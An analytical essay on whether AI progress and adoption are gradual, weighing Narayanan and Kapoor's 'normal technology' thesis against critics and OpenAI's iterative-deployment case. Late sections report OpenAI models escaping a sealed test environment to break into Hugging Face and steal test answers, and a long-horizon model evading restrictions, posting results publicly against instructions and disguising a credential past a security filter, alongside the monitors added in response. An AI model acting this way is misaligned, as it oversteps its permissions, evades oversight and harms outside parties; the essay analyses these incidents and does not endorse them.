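Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few developers. Such policies might help contain a superintelligence. But the knowledge needed to build good models is widespread and training costs fall over time, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Restrictions would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so a single weakness could affect many users, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Windows in the 2000s. Open access would spread power but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can choose between the two approaches by multiplying harms by their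 probabilities, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit harm. Much of this, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help whichever view of AI is right. They would be more cautious with measures such as open model releases, which could backfire if superintelligence arrives, and want policymakers to be ready to change course. They returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay. In its subtitle, as given in *At a glance*, a list of their work, they ask readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance".

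### How fast is AI spreading?

Surveys from 2026 fit the prediction of slow diffusion fairly well. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising gradually. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reported that 37% of surveyed companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. That is higher than the Census share of firms using AI at all, so the two surveys must cover very different kinds of company, and their figures should not be combined.

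Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between occasional and daily use. Their original essay discussed a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, compared with 20% who had adopted personal computers within three years of the first mass-market models. But AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and trying a free chatbot costs much less than buying a computer.

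The guide sums up the point as "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. OpenAI could give every user a new "thinking" model overnight, yet almost a year after the first one came out, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year.

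Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves. They first put this down to a bias in perception, but now think the feeling has a real cause. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they had to decide how to use it. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026) goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* and finds the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

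These surveys are a weak test of a forecast that covers decades. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, the economic gains from AI would be small whether they were arriving as slowly as electricity's did or doubling every year from a tiny base. The growth rate would distinguish the two cases, and McKinsey's flat figure is evidence against rapid doubling. But that figure measures how many companies report an effect, so it would not rise if the effects became ten times larger at the same companies.

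### How fast are the models improving?

Capability has moved much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) found that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-specified tasks had nearly doubled. METR thought that most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. On the invented doubling path, a doubled rate would turn one hour into 64 after a year instead of 8.

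Mathematics shows an even sharper change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, with at most four in any year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not mainly resolving conjectures that a single counterexample could refute.

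None of this directly refutes the prediction about the economy, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly said would hold however fast AI methods improved. It does cast doubt on some of their other expectations. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great creative leaps in which scientists connect distant fields, and that exceptions came mostly from narrow areas such as the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. He presented this as a hypothesis that needed testing. By the end of November AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is not a narrow problem. His broader distinction between tasks with checkable answers and those without holds up better, because a computer can check a proof, though finding an easily checked proof may still take great creativity.

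Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed how they talk about recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide they wrote that the field was nowhere near it. By July 2026 Narayanan considered it achievable in a laboratory. He defended the whole framework only for the period before any discontinuity. He still denied that self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence or put everyone out of work, since a laboratory cannot speed up the clinical trials that a new drug needs or rewrite the laws that govern a profession.

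How much research AI can do by itself remains unclear. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents could not copy the answers because the papers were not online, and the graders had already thought about the problem for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) that agents which did well on easily verified tasks still fell short on more open ones. Two papers are a small sample. The result is also compatible with METR's estimate, since an assistant can double a laboratory's speed without being able to run it.

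### Why a pass-or-fail test can show a jump

The most dramatic recent result comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has them attack simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

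Steady improvement can take AI models from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding, which looks like a leap in ability. Suppose a break-in takes 30 steps, one mistake ruins the attempt, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. The chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 30th power.

| Invented model | Mistakes per 100 steps | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
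|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.1% |
| B | 10 | 4% |
| C | 5 | 21% |
| D | 2.5 | 47% |
| E | 1.25 | 69% |
| F | 0.625 | 83% |

Ten tests of model A would almost certainly produce ten failures, while ten tests of model F would produce about eight successes on average. Without the models in between, or a record of how many steps each attempt completed, nobody could tell this steady improvement from a sudden jump. The change from failure to success therefore can't show whether the Astra models improved steadily. The same is true of the count of mathematical problems, because a proof with one gap gets no credit.

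A smooth rise in ability can still have abrupt consequences. If a theft takes 30 steps, an intruder who can complete only 29 steals nothing until they master the last one, and then they may steal everything.

The table also helps to explain why AI can be dangerous when used by attackers before it is useful to more careful users. A hospital could not use model C for a 30-step procedure, because it would fail nearly four times in five. An attacker could keep trying, and ten independent attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the institute's test was only $168. In a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that poor reliability slows adoption, but it slows careful users much more than reckless ones.

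### The critics and the replies

Some critics accept much of the forecast but reject the label. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. The LessWrong version of the essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that effects that arrive gradually at first may look continuous with those of past technologies, but that it's a mistake to infer from this that AI is the same kind of thing. oliviahelens still supports some of the pair's policies, but for the opposite reason, arguing that because AI is abnormal, defenders shouldn't slow down while their adversaries speed up.

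The same critic suspects that the thesis became popular because people want it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account gives this some support. They say that a disappointing product drew readers to the essay, although its argument does not depend on products disappointing. They also found that many people responsible for AI strategy in various industries had been doubting their own cautious plans because of the hype, and that the essay gave them a framework for what they already believed. Reassurance was probably part of the appeal, but the forecast could be correct even if readers liked it for bad reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their view is not especially soothing, since they expect painful changes to work and institutions, and that only people in Silicon Valley would mistake them for sceptics.

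*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that strict speed limits constrain progress, and that people can control AI without first aligning it with human intentions. It also objects to setting aside risks because they seem speculative or distant.

The disagreement depends largely on where AI systems have to learn. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the two views, says that for Narayanan and Kapoor, each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because only real use reveals what needs fixing. In *AI 2027*, most of the progress happens inside a laboratory. An AI that became superhuman at programming might develop general skills, such as planning, that would let it master other work with little feedback from the world.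 If so, the self-driving car's twenty years on public roads would be a poor guide to the pace of AI progress, and AI would take over decisions and delivery as well as coding.

Alexander, who argued for *AI 2027* in the exchange, treats recursive self-improvement as decisive and was surprised that the essay barely discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. They also warned that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it, because the parts of their view support one another.

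Another dispute concerns how far AI can outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, under no pressure to forecast as well as possible, so there was little reason to think they had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor said he had misunderstood them. They meant people equipped with modern data and tools, including AI, and they think elections are largely unpredictable for anyone. The forecasting claim is one of their more testable ones, because researchers can score human teams and AI systems on the same questions.

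Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside obstacles is strongest for benefits such as new medicines, which need trials on thousands of people, and weaker for activities that need nobody's permission. A mathematician does not need a regulator's approval to accept a proof, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready. OpenAI's agents were already doing more work than its human researchers. The attack on Hugging Face is an even harder case for them, because they wrote in the guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. They could answer that connecting an agent to any outside system amounts to deployment, and that better containment would have prevented the attack. That would save the principle, but it would also mean that the danger can arise before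 any customer has adopted the model.

The two camps agree more on policy than on forecasts. In their joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and co-authors (November 2025) agreed that AI could still fail at routine tasks in 2029 even as its economic impact rivalled the internet's. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They supported openness from developers, independent audits, governments able to track AI progress, and a ban on recursive self-improvement that is not monitored by outsiders.

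### Which senses of "gradual" hold up

The evidence is clearest against the idea that AI progress is slow. METR's estimate and the mathematical results both point to acceleration, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on slow progress.

Whether progress has been continuous is harder to judge. METR found a faster rate of improvement, not a single enormous leap. But a forecast that extrapolated Anthropic's earlier trend would have been about a year's worth of progress behind within a year, so progress was not continuous in the forecasters' sense of following the old curve. In mathematics, any forecast based on the previous record of four major problems a year would have failed completely.

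There is good evidence that AI spreads slowly through most of the economy, where firms have to train staff, satisfy regulators and reorganise before they gain much from it, but little evidence that it spreads slowly inside the AI companies, which use their tools as soon as they build them. Daily life has probably stayed ordinary for many of the 84% of American employees who don't use AI at work every day, but that is not evidence of what the most advanced systems can do.

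This combination creates a difficulty for resilience, the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Governments, hospitals and banks would have to build most of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect these institutions to take decades to adapt. They favour resilience partly because they recognise that regulation lags behind technology, and resilience does not require anyone to predict the next danger. But if models keep improving at the 2026 rate, the defences will have to spread faster than new practices usually do under the normal-technology thesis.

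## Why do critics call the companies' gradual account complacent?

Critics complain that the AI companies, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, don't specify which parts of the process they expect to be slow, and that their talk of a smooth transition is complacent. This charge can mean that the companies' account is wrong or badly argued, or that it makes people less watchful even where it is right. Most of the detailed criticism attacks the reasoning in two texts from 2025, OpenAI's safety page of March and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* of June.

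### Does "continuous" mean "manageable"?

One of MIRI's writers, speaking personally, accused OpenAI of "doublespeak" about pace. OpenAI had written that it now expected a continuous series of systems rather than a sudden leap to AGI, which it considered good news for learning by trial and error. MIRI's writer could find no meaning of "continuous" that supported that conclusion. If it means that progress follows the existing trend, it offers little comfort, because a trend can lead predictably to disaster. If it means "slow", it contradicts OpenAI's own forecast that the future world will differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s.

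OpenAI's text supports only part of this criticism. OpenAI never wrote that change would be slow, and it warned that some disruption might be unavoidable. It expected AGI's transformative impact to start within a few years but didn't say how long the transformation would take. MIRI's writer reported this correctly at first but later turned it into a forecast that centuries of change would fit into a few years, which OpenAI may well believe but did not write.

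The MIRI response overlooks another sense of "continuous". OpenAI contrasted a single leap with "a series of systems of increasing usefulness", so its concern was how much each system differs from the one before. If that difference is small, flaws in the current model are a fair guide to flaws in its successor, however soon the successor arrives.

But developers also need time to learn. Suppose they take eight months to notice a flaw in a released model, understand it and fix it. If ability doubles every year, the newest model will be about 1.6 times as capable as the flawed one when the fix is ready. If it doubles every four months, the newest model will be four times as capable, and the fix may no longer work. OpenAI's other hope, that releasing models in steps will "give society time to adapt", depends even more on how much time passes between them. The charge of contradiction therefore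 goes too far, but MIRI's writer was right that OpenAI should have explained how fast it expected AGI to develop and why it had changed its mind.

Altman has used "singularity" just as loosely. In older accounts, the singularity comes from recursive self-improvement, a threshold that people can in principle check, as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil describes it as an unmistakable break. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, people could treat each new ability as another sign that Altman's version of the transformation has arrived, which makes the claim very hard to refute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman thought AI had crossed the old threshold. Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

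### The dispute over GPT-2

On its safety page, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old expectation of a sudden leap to AGI. When the company announced the model in February 2019, it gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration and withheld the full version. Many academics thought its fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model, with no great harm.

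Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and was closely involved in discussions about the GPT-2 release, rejected OpenAI's explanation. He wrote that "none of it" rested on expecting a leap, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each step, so Brundage saw the release as an early case of iterative deployment. He feared that the new account treated concerns as alarmist and required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could act on them, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping".

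The passage exists in two versions. Zvi quoted wording that differs from the current page in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, while Nolan had already quoted the current wording on 7 March 2025.

| Subject | Version Zvi quoted | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of caution | "disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| Role of caution | Expecting a leap "leads to" it | "safety lessons come from" it |
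| GPT-2 | "we didn’t release the model" | "we initially didn’t release the model" |

"Outsized" caution is a milder phrase than "disproportionate" caution, which means too much of it. The current version also presents caution as a way to learn, and it no longer implies that OpenAI never released GPT-2. But in both versions OpenAI says it was cautious because it expected a leap, and Brundage denied that this was the reason.

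Whether OpenAI was too cautious depends on what people knew in 2019. If its staff had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, a delay of a few months could have been sensible, even though it would have looked silly afterwards 19 times out of 20. Zvi defends the decision on these grounds. Critics wanted the full model openly available at once, when nobody understood what its effects would be, and OpenAI could not have switched it off once people had their own copies.

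*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision to withhold GPT-2. Clark compared forecasting with trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison noted that by the time of the essay, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20, so withholding a model only delays wider access to its capabilities.

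Other parts of OpenAI's page count against Brundage's fear. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it aimed to develop safeguards early, even for risks that were not yet doing harm. A company that followed this rule would not wait for proof of imminent danger. Brundage bases his case mainly on one paragraph of history. Such a paragraph can still matter, because employees who keep hearing that their predecessors' caution was an embarrassing mistake may hesitate to be cautious themselves, whatever the official rule.

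MIRI's writer questioned whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, and argued that a company which thinks its product could cause human extinction must first show that it won't. OpenAI's plan relies on using increasingly intelligent AI to align superintelligence, an approach the company admitted was "not yet proven". The writer compared OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco-industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement about global warming. The comparison is harsh, since OpenAI itself listed misaligned AI among the dangers.

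OpenAI has since moved towards MIRI's position. The rule Altman proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026 would put the burden of proof on the developer. In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI also promised to support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

### What a calm world can show

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that superintelligence was close and yet the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". OpenAI similarly remarked in November 2025 on how little had changed once computers could hold a conversation. Zvi replied that the world becomes strange when something is built, not when people are close to building it, and he called the quiet of 2025 the "calm before the storm".

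A calm 2025 is weak evidence that life with superintelligence will be gentle. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a gentle future and a catastrophic one, where the catastrophe comes only once superintelligence exists. They should expect 2025 to be fairly calm either way, with a probability of perhaps 95% if the future is gentle and 90% if it is catastrophic. After a calm year, their probability of a gentle future rises from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

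The calm of 2025 is much better evidence against people who predicted early upheaval. If such a calm year had only a 20% chance under the rival theory, the same calculation would raise the probability of the gentle theory to 83%. Altman could fairly cite the calm against a forecaster who had expected mass unemployment by then, but not against Zvi.

Altman argued that workers found new things to do after the Industrial Revolution. Zvi objects that people adapted by using better tools, while remaining the most capable agents. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could look for a job that no loom could do. If AI and robots also do the new jobs better, the weaver has no such job to find, and people cannot adapt at all if AI kills them.

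Zvi uses chess as his example. Chess programs lost to people at first, then began to beat them. For a brief period a person working with a program could still beat a program alone, but eventually the person added nothing. Zvi makes an exception for activities that only count if a human does them, which is why people still enjoy playing chess against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject his premise, because they expect people to stay in control and keep doing the parts of a job that AI cannot. Evidence from past technologies can't settle the dispute, because none of them could do everything that people do.

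Zvi also finds Altman's standard for an ordinary life very low. People in 1000 BCE probably loved their families, played games and swam in lakes too, so predicting that people in the 2030s will do the same is little more than predicting that they will be alive.

Even if AI's abilities rise smoothly, a safety measure can fail suddenly. In his critique of OpenAI's page, Zvi expects some precautions to stop working at about the time when failure becomes more dangerous, because greater ability causes both. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI models found an unknown software flaw, escaped a sealed test environment, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. OpenAI's earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of such an environment. According to Shivam, Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days, and the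 models changed tactics whenever a defence blocked them.

Sceptics about AI's abilities blame OpenAI's staff for the attack. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus points out that a human launched the test and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, the information-systems scholars Riemer and Peter (2026) call the break-in a gross failure of security governance. They also argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs. That is true of a single model, but companies now use each model to help build the next one.

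The sceptics' explanation of the attack is hardly reassuring. Altman expects a manageable transition partly because people and institutions will keep up with the technology, but in this case OpenAI itself failed to keep up. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, thinks Altman may be right about a "gentler singularity" and sees no evidence of a runaway cycle. But he advises businesses to work out what evidence would show AI's autonomy growing faster than their controls. A company could look for that evidence even while daily life still felt normal.

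### Gentle on average, harsh in places

A transition that is gentle for most people can still be terrible for the rest. Altman himself expected some "very hard parts", including the loss of whole classes of jobs. Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000. Ninety get a 10% raise, while the other ten lose their jobs and live on $20,000. Average income rises by 3%, to $51,500, even though a tenth of the workers have lost 60% of their income.

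The winners in this example could compensate the losers and still be better off, but they might choose not to. Altman wrote only that richer societies would be able to "entertain" new policies, and the commentator Matt Yglesias wished he would name some. Zvi sees why Altman might not, since proposing painful trade-offs before they are necessary invites attack. Zvi expects a very rich world to treat its less fortunate members rather well, but warns that nothing would force it to.

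In March 2026, Altman admitted at a BlackRock conference that the traditional balance between labour and capital was shifting drastically, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that almost every company making layoffs blamed AI, whether or not AI was the cause. If he was right, neither layoff announcements nor an average that shows little change can establish how many people AI has put out of work.

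How harsh the change feels depends heavily on its speed. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of an occupation's original members retire each year. The occupation could then shrink by half over 20 years without dismissing anyone, as long as it stopped hiring. If it had to shrink by half in two years, retirements would remove only 5% of the original workforce, and another 45% would have to leave. Young people would struggle to enter the occupation in either case.

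Speed is also why some economic optimists find Altman's account plausible. James Pethokoukis of *Faster, Please!* is broadly sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis because important technologies have usually taken a while to raise productivity after leaving the laboratory. In June 2025, he saw no sign of a very short timeline in broad economic data, business adoption rates or financial markets. More than a year later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly said that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life. This is a good reply for occupations in which firms adopt AI slowly, but it is less helpful to programmers, whose tools change within months.

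Computer security is another exception, because attackers can adopt a new model without retraining a workforce. Clark said at the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meeting in Bangkok that the advances that made AI better at coding had also made it better at cyberattacks. Defenders and criminals were now racing to use the same abilities. In the speech, published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) predicted that faster scientific progress would feel "confusing and disorienting" and bring great wealth and potentially great peril. That is quite different from Altman's "impressive but manageable", though both men expected enormous benefits.

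Some of the disruption doesn't require an attacker. In November 2026, Zvi noted in *AI #195* that cyber incidents had risen again that week. In most cases the organisations said nobody had attacked them, and blamed either AI for overloading their systems or urgent security patches for crashing them.

### The case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI's best defence is that nobody can predict from theory alone how a complex system will fail. Developers test for the failures they can imagine, but users soon do things the developers didn't expect. Releasing models in steps lets a company find these problems while the models are still fairly weak, and lets everyone else learn what AI does before it becomes more powerful. If the company instead kept its work secret until it had a very powerful system, both it and the public would have to learn everything at once.

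Release can also expose misuse. In a comment to a US government agency on open models, OpenAI described hackers who had used its models to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could cut them off because the models ran on its own computers. If it had published the models' weights, the numerical settings needed to run a copy, the hackers could have continued without contacting the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence for the approach. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture of Erdős. The company let some of its staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat. The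 model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sealed environment, then posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions required. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security filter.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Many of its safety controls checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to an unacceptable result. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

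This is good evidence for limited trials, but weaker evidence for public release. OpenAI found the failures because it had restricted access, watched closely and could stop. Zvi, who supports iterative deployment for current models, also argues that companies can be far more aggressive in closed trials than in public releases because they have better options if something goes wrong. He thinks releasing models in steps works well only if developers use what they learn to decide when to stop.

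Using a model more widely reveals rarer failures but also causes more harm. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A trial of 30,000 has a 95% chance but would cause about three harmful incidents, while a public release covering a million tasks would cause about 100. The larger closed trial looks like the best choice if its users resemble the public. But a company's own staff will not include many fraudsters or lonely teenagers, so some failures will appear only after release.

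Closed trials can also harm outsiders. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public post, but other researchers had already seen the method, in this case a useful training technique, and used it in their own work. Within days of publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which had come from an internal test with no customers involved. The company had deliberately reduced the safeguards for that test, so the attack doesn't show that the new monitor failed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI announced tighter controls on test environments, network access and permissions across its research systems.

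When OpenAI's safety page came out, outside experts warned about the limits of gradual release. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, objected that gradual rollouts might expose the public to harmful abilities before the company had fully dealt with them. OpenAI's page partly addresses Chaudhry's objection, because the company said it might limit riskier models to trusted users. It did not say how it would recognise a model so different from the last one that the old lessons no longer applied.

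Releases have become more frequent since then. According to Shivam, 444 days separated Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from Claude Opus 4. The next two gaps were 186 and 73 days, and the average in 2026 was roughly 60. Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, so shorter gaps do not prove faster progress. Smaller and more frequent steps may help developers learn, as Trager suggests. But they give no extra time to a school or court that needs two years to change its rules, because about twelve releases will come out before it finishes.

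Releasing a model can even reduce the time society has to adapt. Zvi argues that ChatGPT mainly acted as a "starting gun" that hugely increased use, interest and investment across the industry and brought OpenAI much more capital. If so, ChatGPT gave people an early chance to adapt but also made the next models arrive sooner. OpenAI's argument includes only the first effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell whether society gained or lost time overall.

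### Can an accurate account lull people?

Some critics worry more about how the companies' words affect people than about whether the companies are right. A reader can easily take "gentle" to mean "slow". In the same month that Altman announced that the takeoff had begun, Fortune (2025) inferred from the title of his essay that he seemed to belong to the "slow—or at least, slowish—takeoff camp". The reporter knew that "takeoff" was a technical term and had read Altman's forecast of useful robots by 2027. Readers who know less probably make the same inference.

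Zvi found it hard not to read the essay as a request to be left unregulated. Pethokoukis sympathized with the thesis but described the essay as an effort to make radical change "feel digestible" and weaken resistance. Neither reading shows that the essay reassured people. Readers who notice an attempt to reassure them may become more suspicious, as Zvi and Pethokoukis did.

Other writers see the danger in the change itself. Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* suggested that the singularity's gentleness might be its "most dangerous aspect". Torres's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026) described many people as "growing inured" to the digitisation of everything as AI enters every part of their lives. If familiarity with the products dulls people's concern, it would do so even without Altman's writing, and a more alarming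 essay might not undo it.

Alarming statements have not reliably alarmed people either. In September 2026, after OpenAI had published a series of worried posts, Newton observed in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk as a fantasy despite years of ominous talk. He thought the companies made poor messengers because people could reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or trying to shape regulation in their own favour. A post that drew 159 million views finally brought the subject to the centre of conversation, and it came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic.

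## Do people underreact to change that comes in small steps?

People who fear that familiarity dulls concern often tell the story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in slowly heated water until it dies. If people behave the same way, gradual progress in AI could leave them unworried however AI companies describe it.

The boiling-frog story is mostly wrong about frogs. For *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (2020), Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho gradually heated young bullfrogs in a dry metal container with a half-open lid. All 15 fully hydrated frogs got out, and the heating rate made no difference. Their average body temperature when they left was 35.9 °C, close to the roughly 36.8 °C at which similar frogs could no longer turn themselves over. But of 15 frogs that had lost water equal to a fifth of their body weight, eight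 stayed in the container and died. In 1875 the German scientist Carl Fratscher reported that healthy frogs sat still in warming water until they stopped breathing when he heated them by about 0.12 °C a minute, which is slower than any rate in the 2020 experiment.

Some evidence suggests a similar effect in people. *How to subsidize contributions to public goods* (Offerman and van der Veen, 2015) describes an experiment in which people could pay towards something that benefited the whole group. The researchers raised a subsidy on these payments either quickly or very slowly. A large rise had a strong effect when it was quick but only a modest one when it was gradual. A smaller rise had a modest effect at either speed. A subsidy is an incentive, not a danger, so the result shows only that people can respond less to a large change when it comes slowly.

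### The same warming in two graphs

The most relevant experiments on how people perceive a gradual threat concern climate change. They began when Grace Liu, then a Princeton undergraduate, learned that the local lake had not frozen over for several years. The town had escaped floods and wildfires, but residents missed skating on the lake, Liu's team recounts in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. The team wondered whether a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the lake froze, would make people notice a trend they overlooked in temperatures.

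In the manuscript *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this on 799 Americans recruited online. Everyone read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. About half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made 18 pairs of graphs, with an equally strong trend in both graphs of each pair. Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The team excluded 33 people who failed an attention check or looked at the graph for less than two seconds.

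They later repeated the experiment with 247 people and records from five real lakes. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating (1–10) | Fictional town, temperature graph | Fictional town, lake graph | Real lakes, temperature graph | Real lakes, lake graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in how often the lake froze | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

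People who saw only the lake graph perceived a larger change in temperature than people who saw the temperatures themselves. The difference remained when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures for another group, so missing the upward trend can't be the whole explanation. The result also held in a replication with 440 people. The five real lakes had the strongest freezing trends in the researchers' data, so the effect might be smaller for a typical lake.

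The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect on perceived impact of d = 0.40 in the main experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a random person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time (57% to 65% across the confidence interval), compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is therefore real but modest, and people who saw the same graph still disagreed widely.

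The experiment can't show which group was right, because there is no correct rating of how affected a fictional town is on a ten-point scale. The temperature graph may have made people underreact, or the lake graph may have made them overreact. The participants also saw eighty years of data at once, whereas people living through a change see it a little at a time. The researchers measured perceived impact and left willingness to act on it to future work.

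### Why people see a jump that isn't there

Suppose the chance that a lake freezes falls steadily from 90% to 10% over eighty years. Nearly every early winter is a "yes" and nearly every late one a "no", with a mix in between, so people can easily conclude that the lake suddenly stopped freezing around the midpoint. Liu and colleagues thought this illusion might help explain their result.

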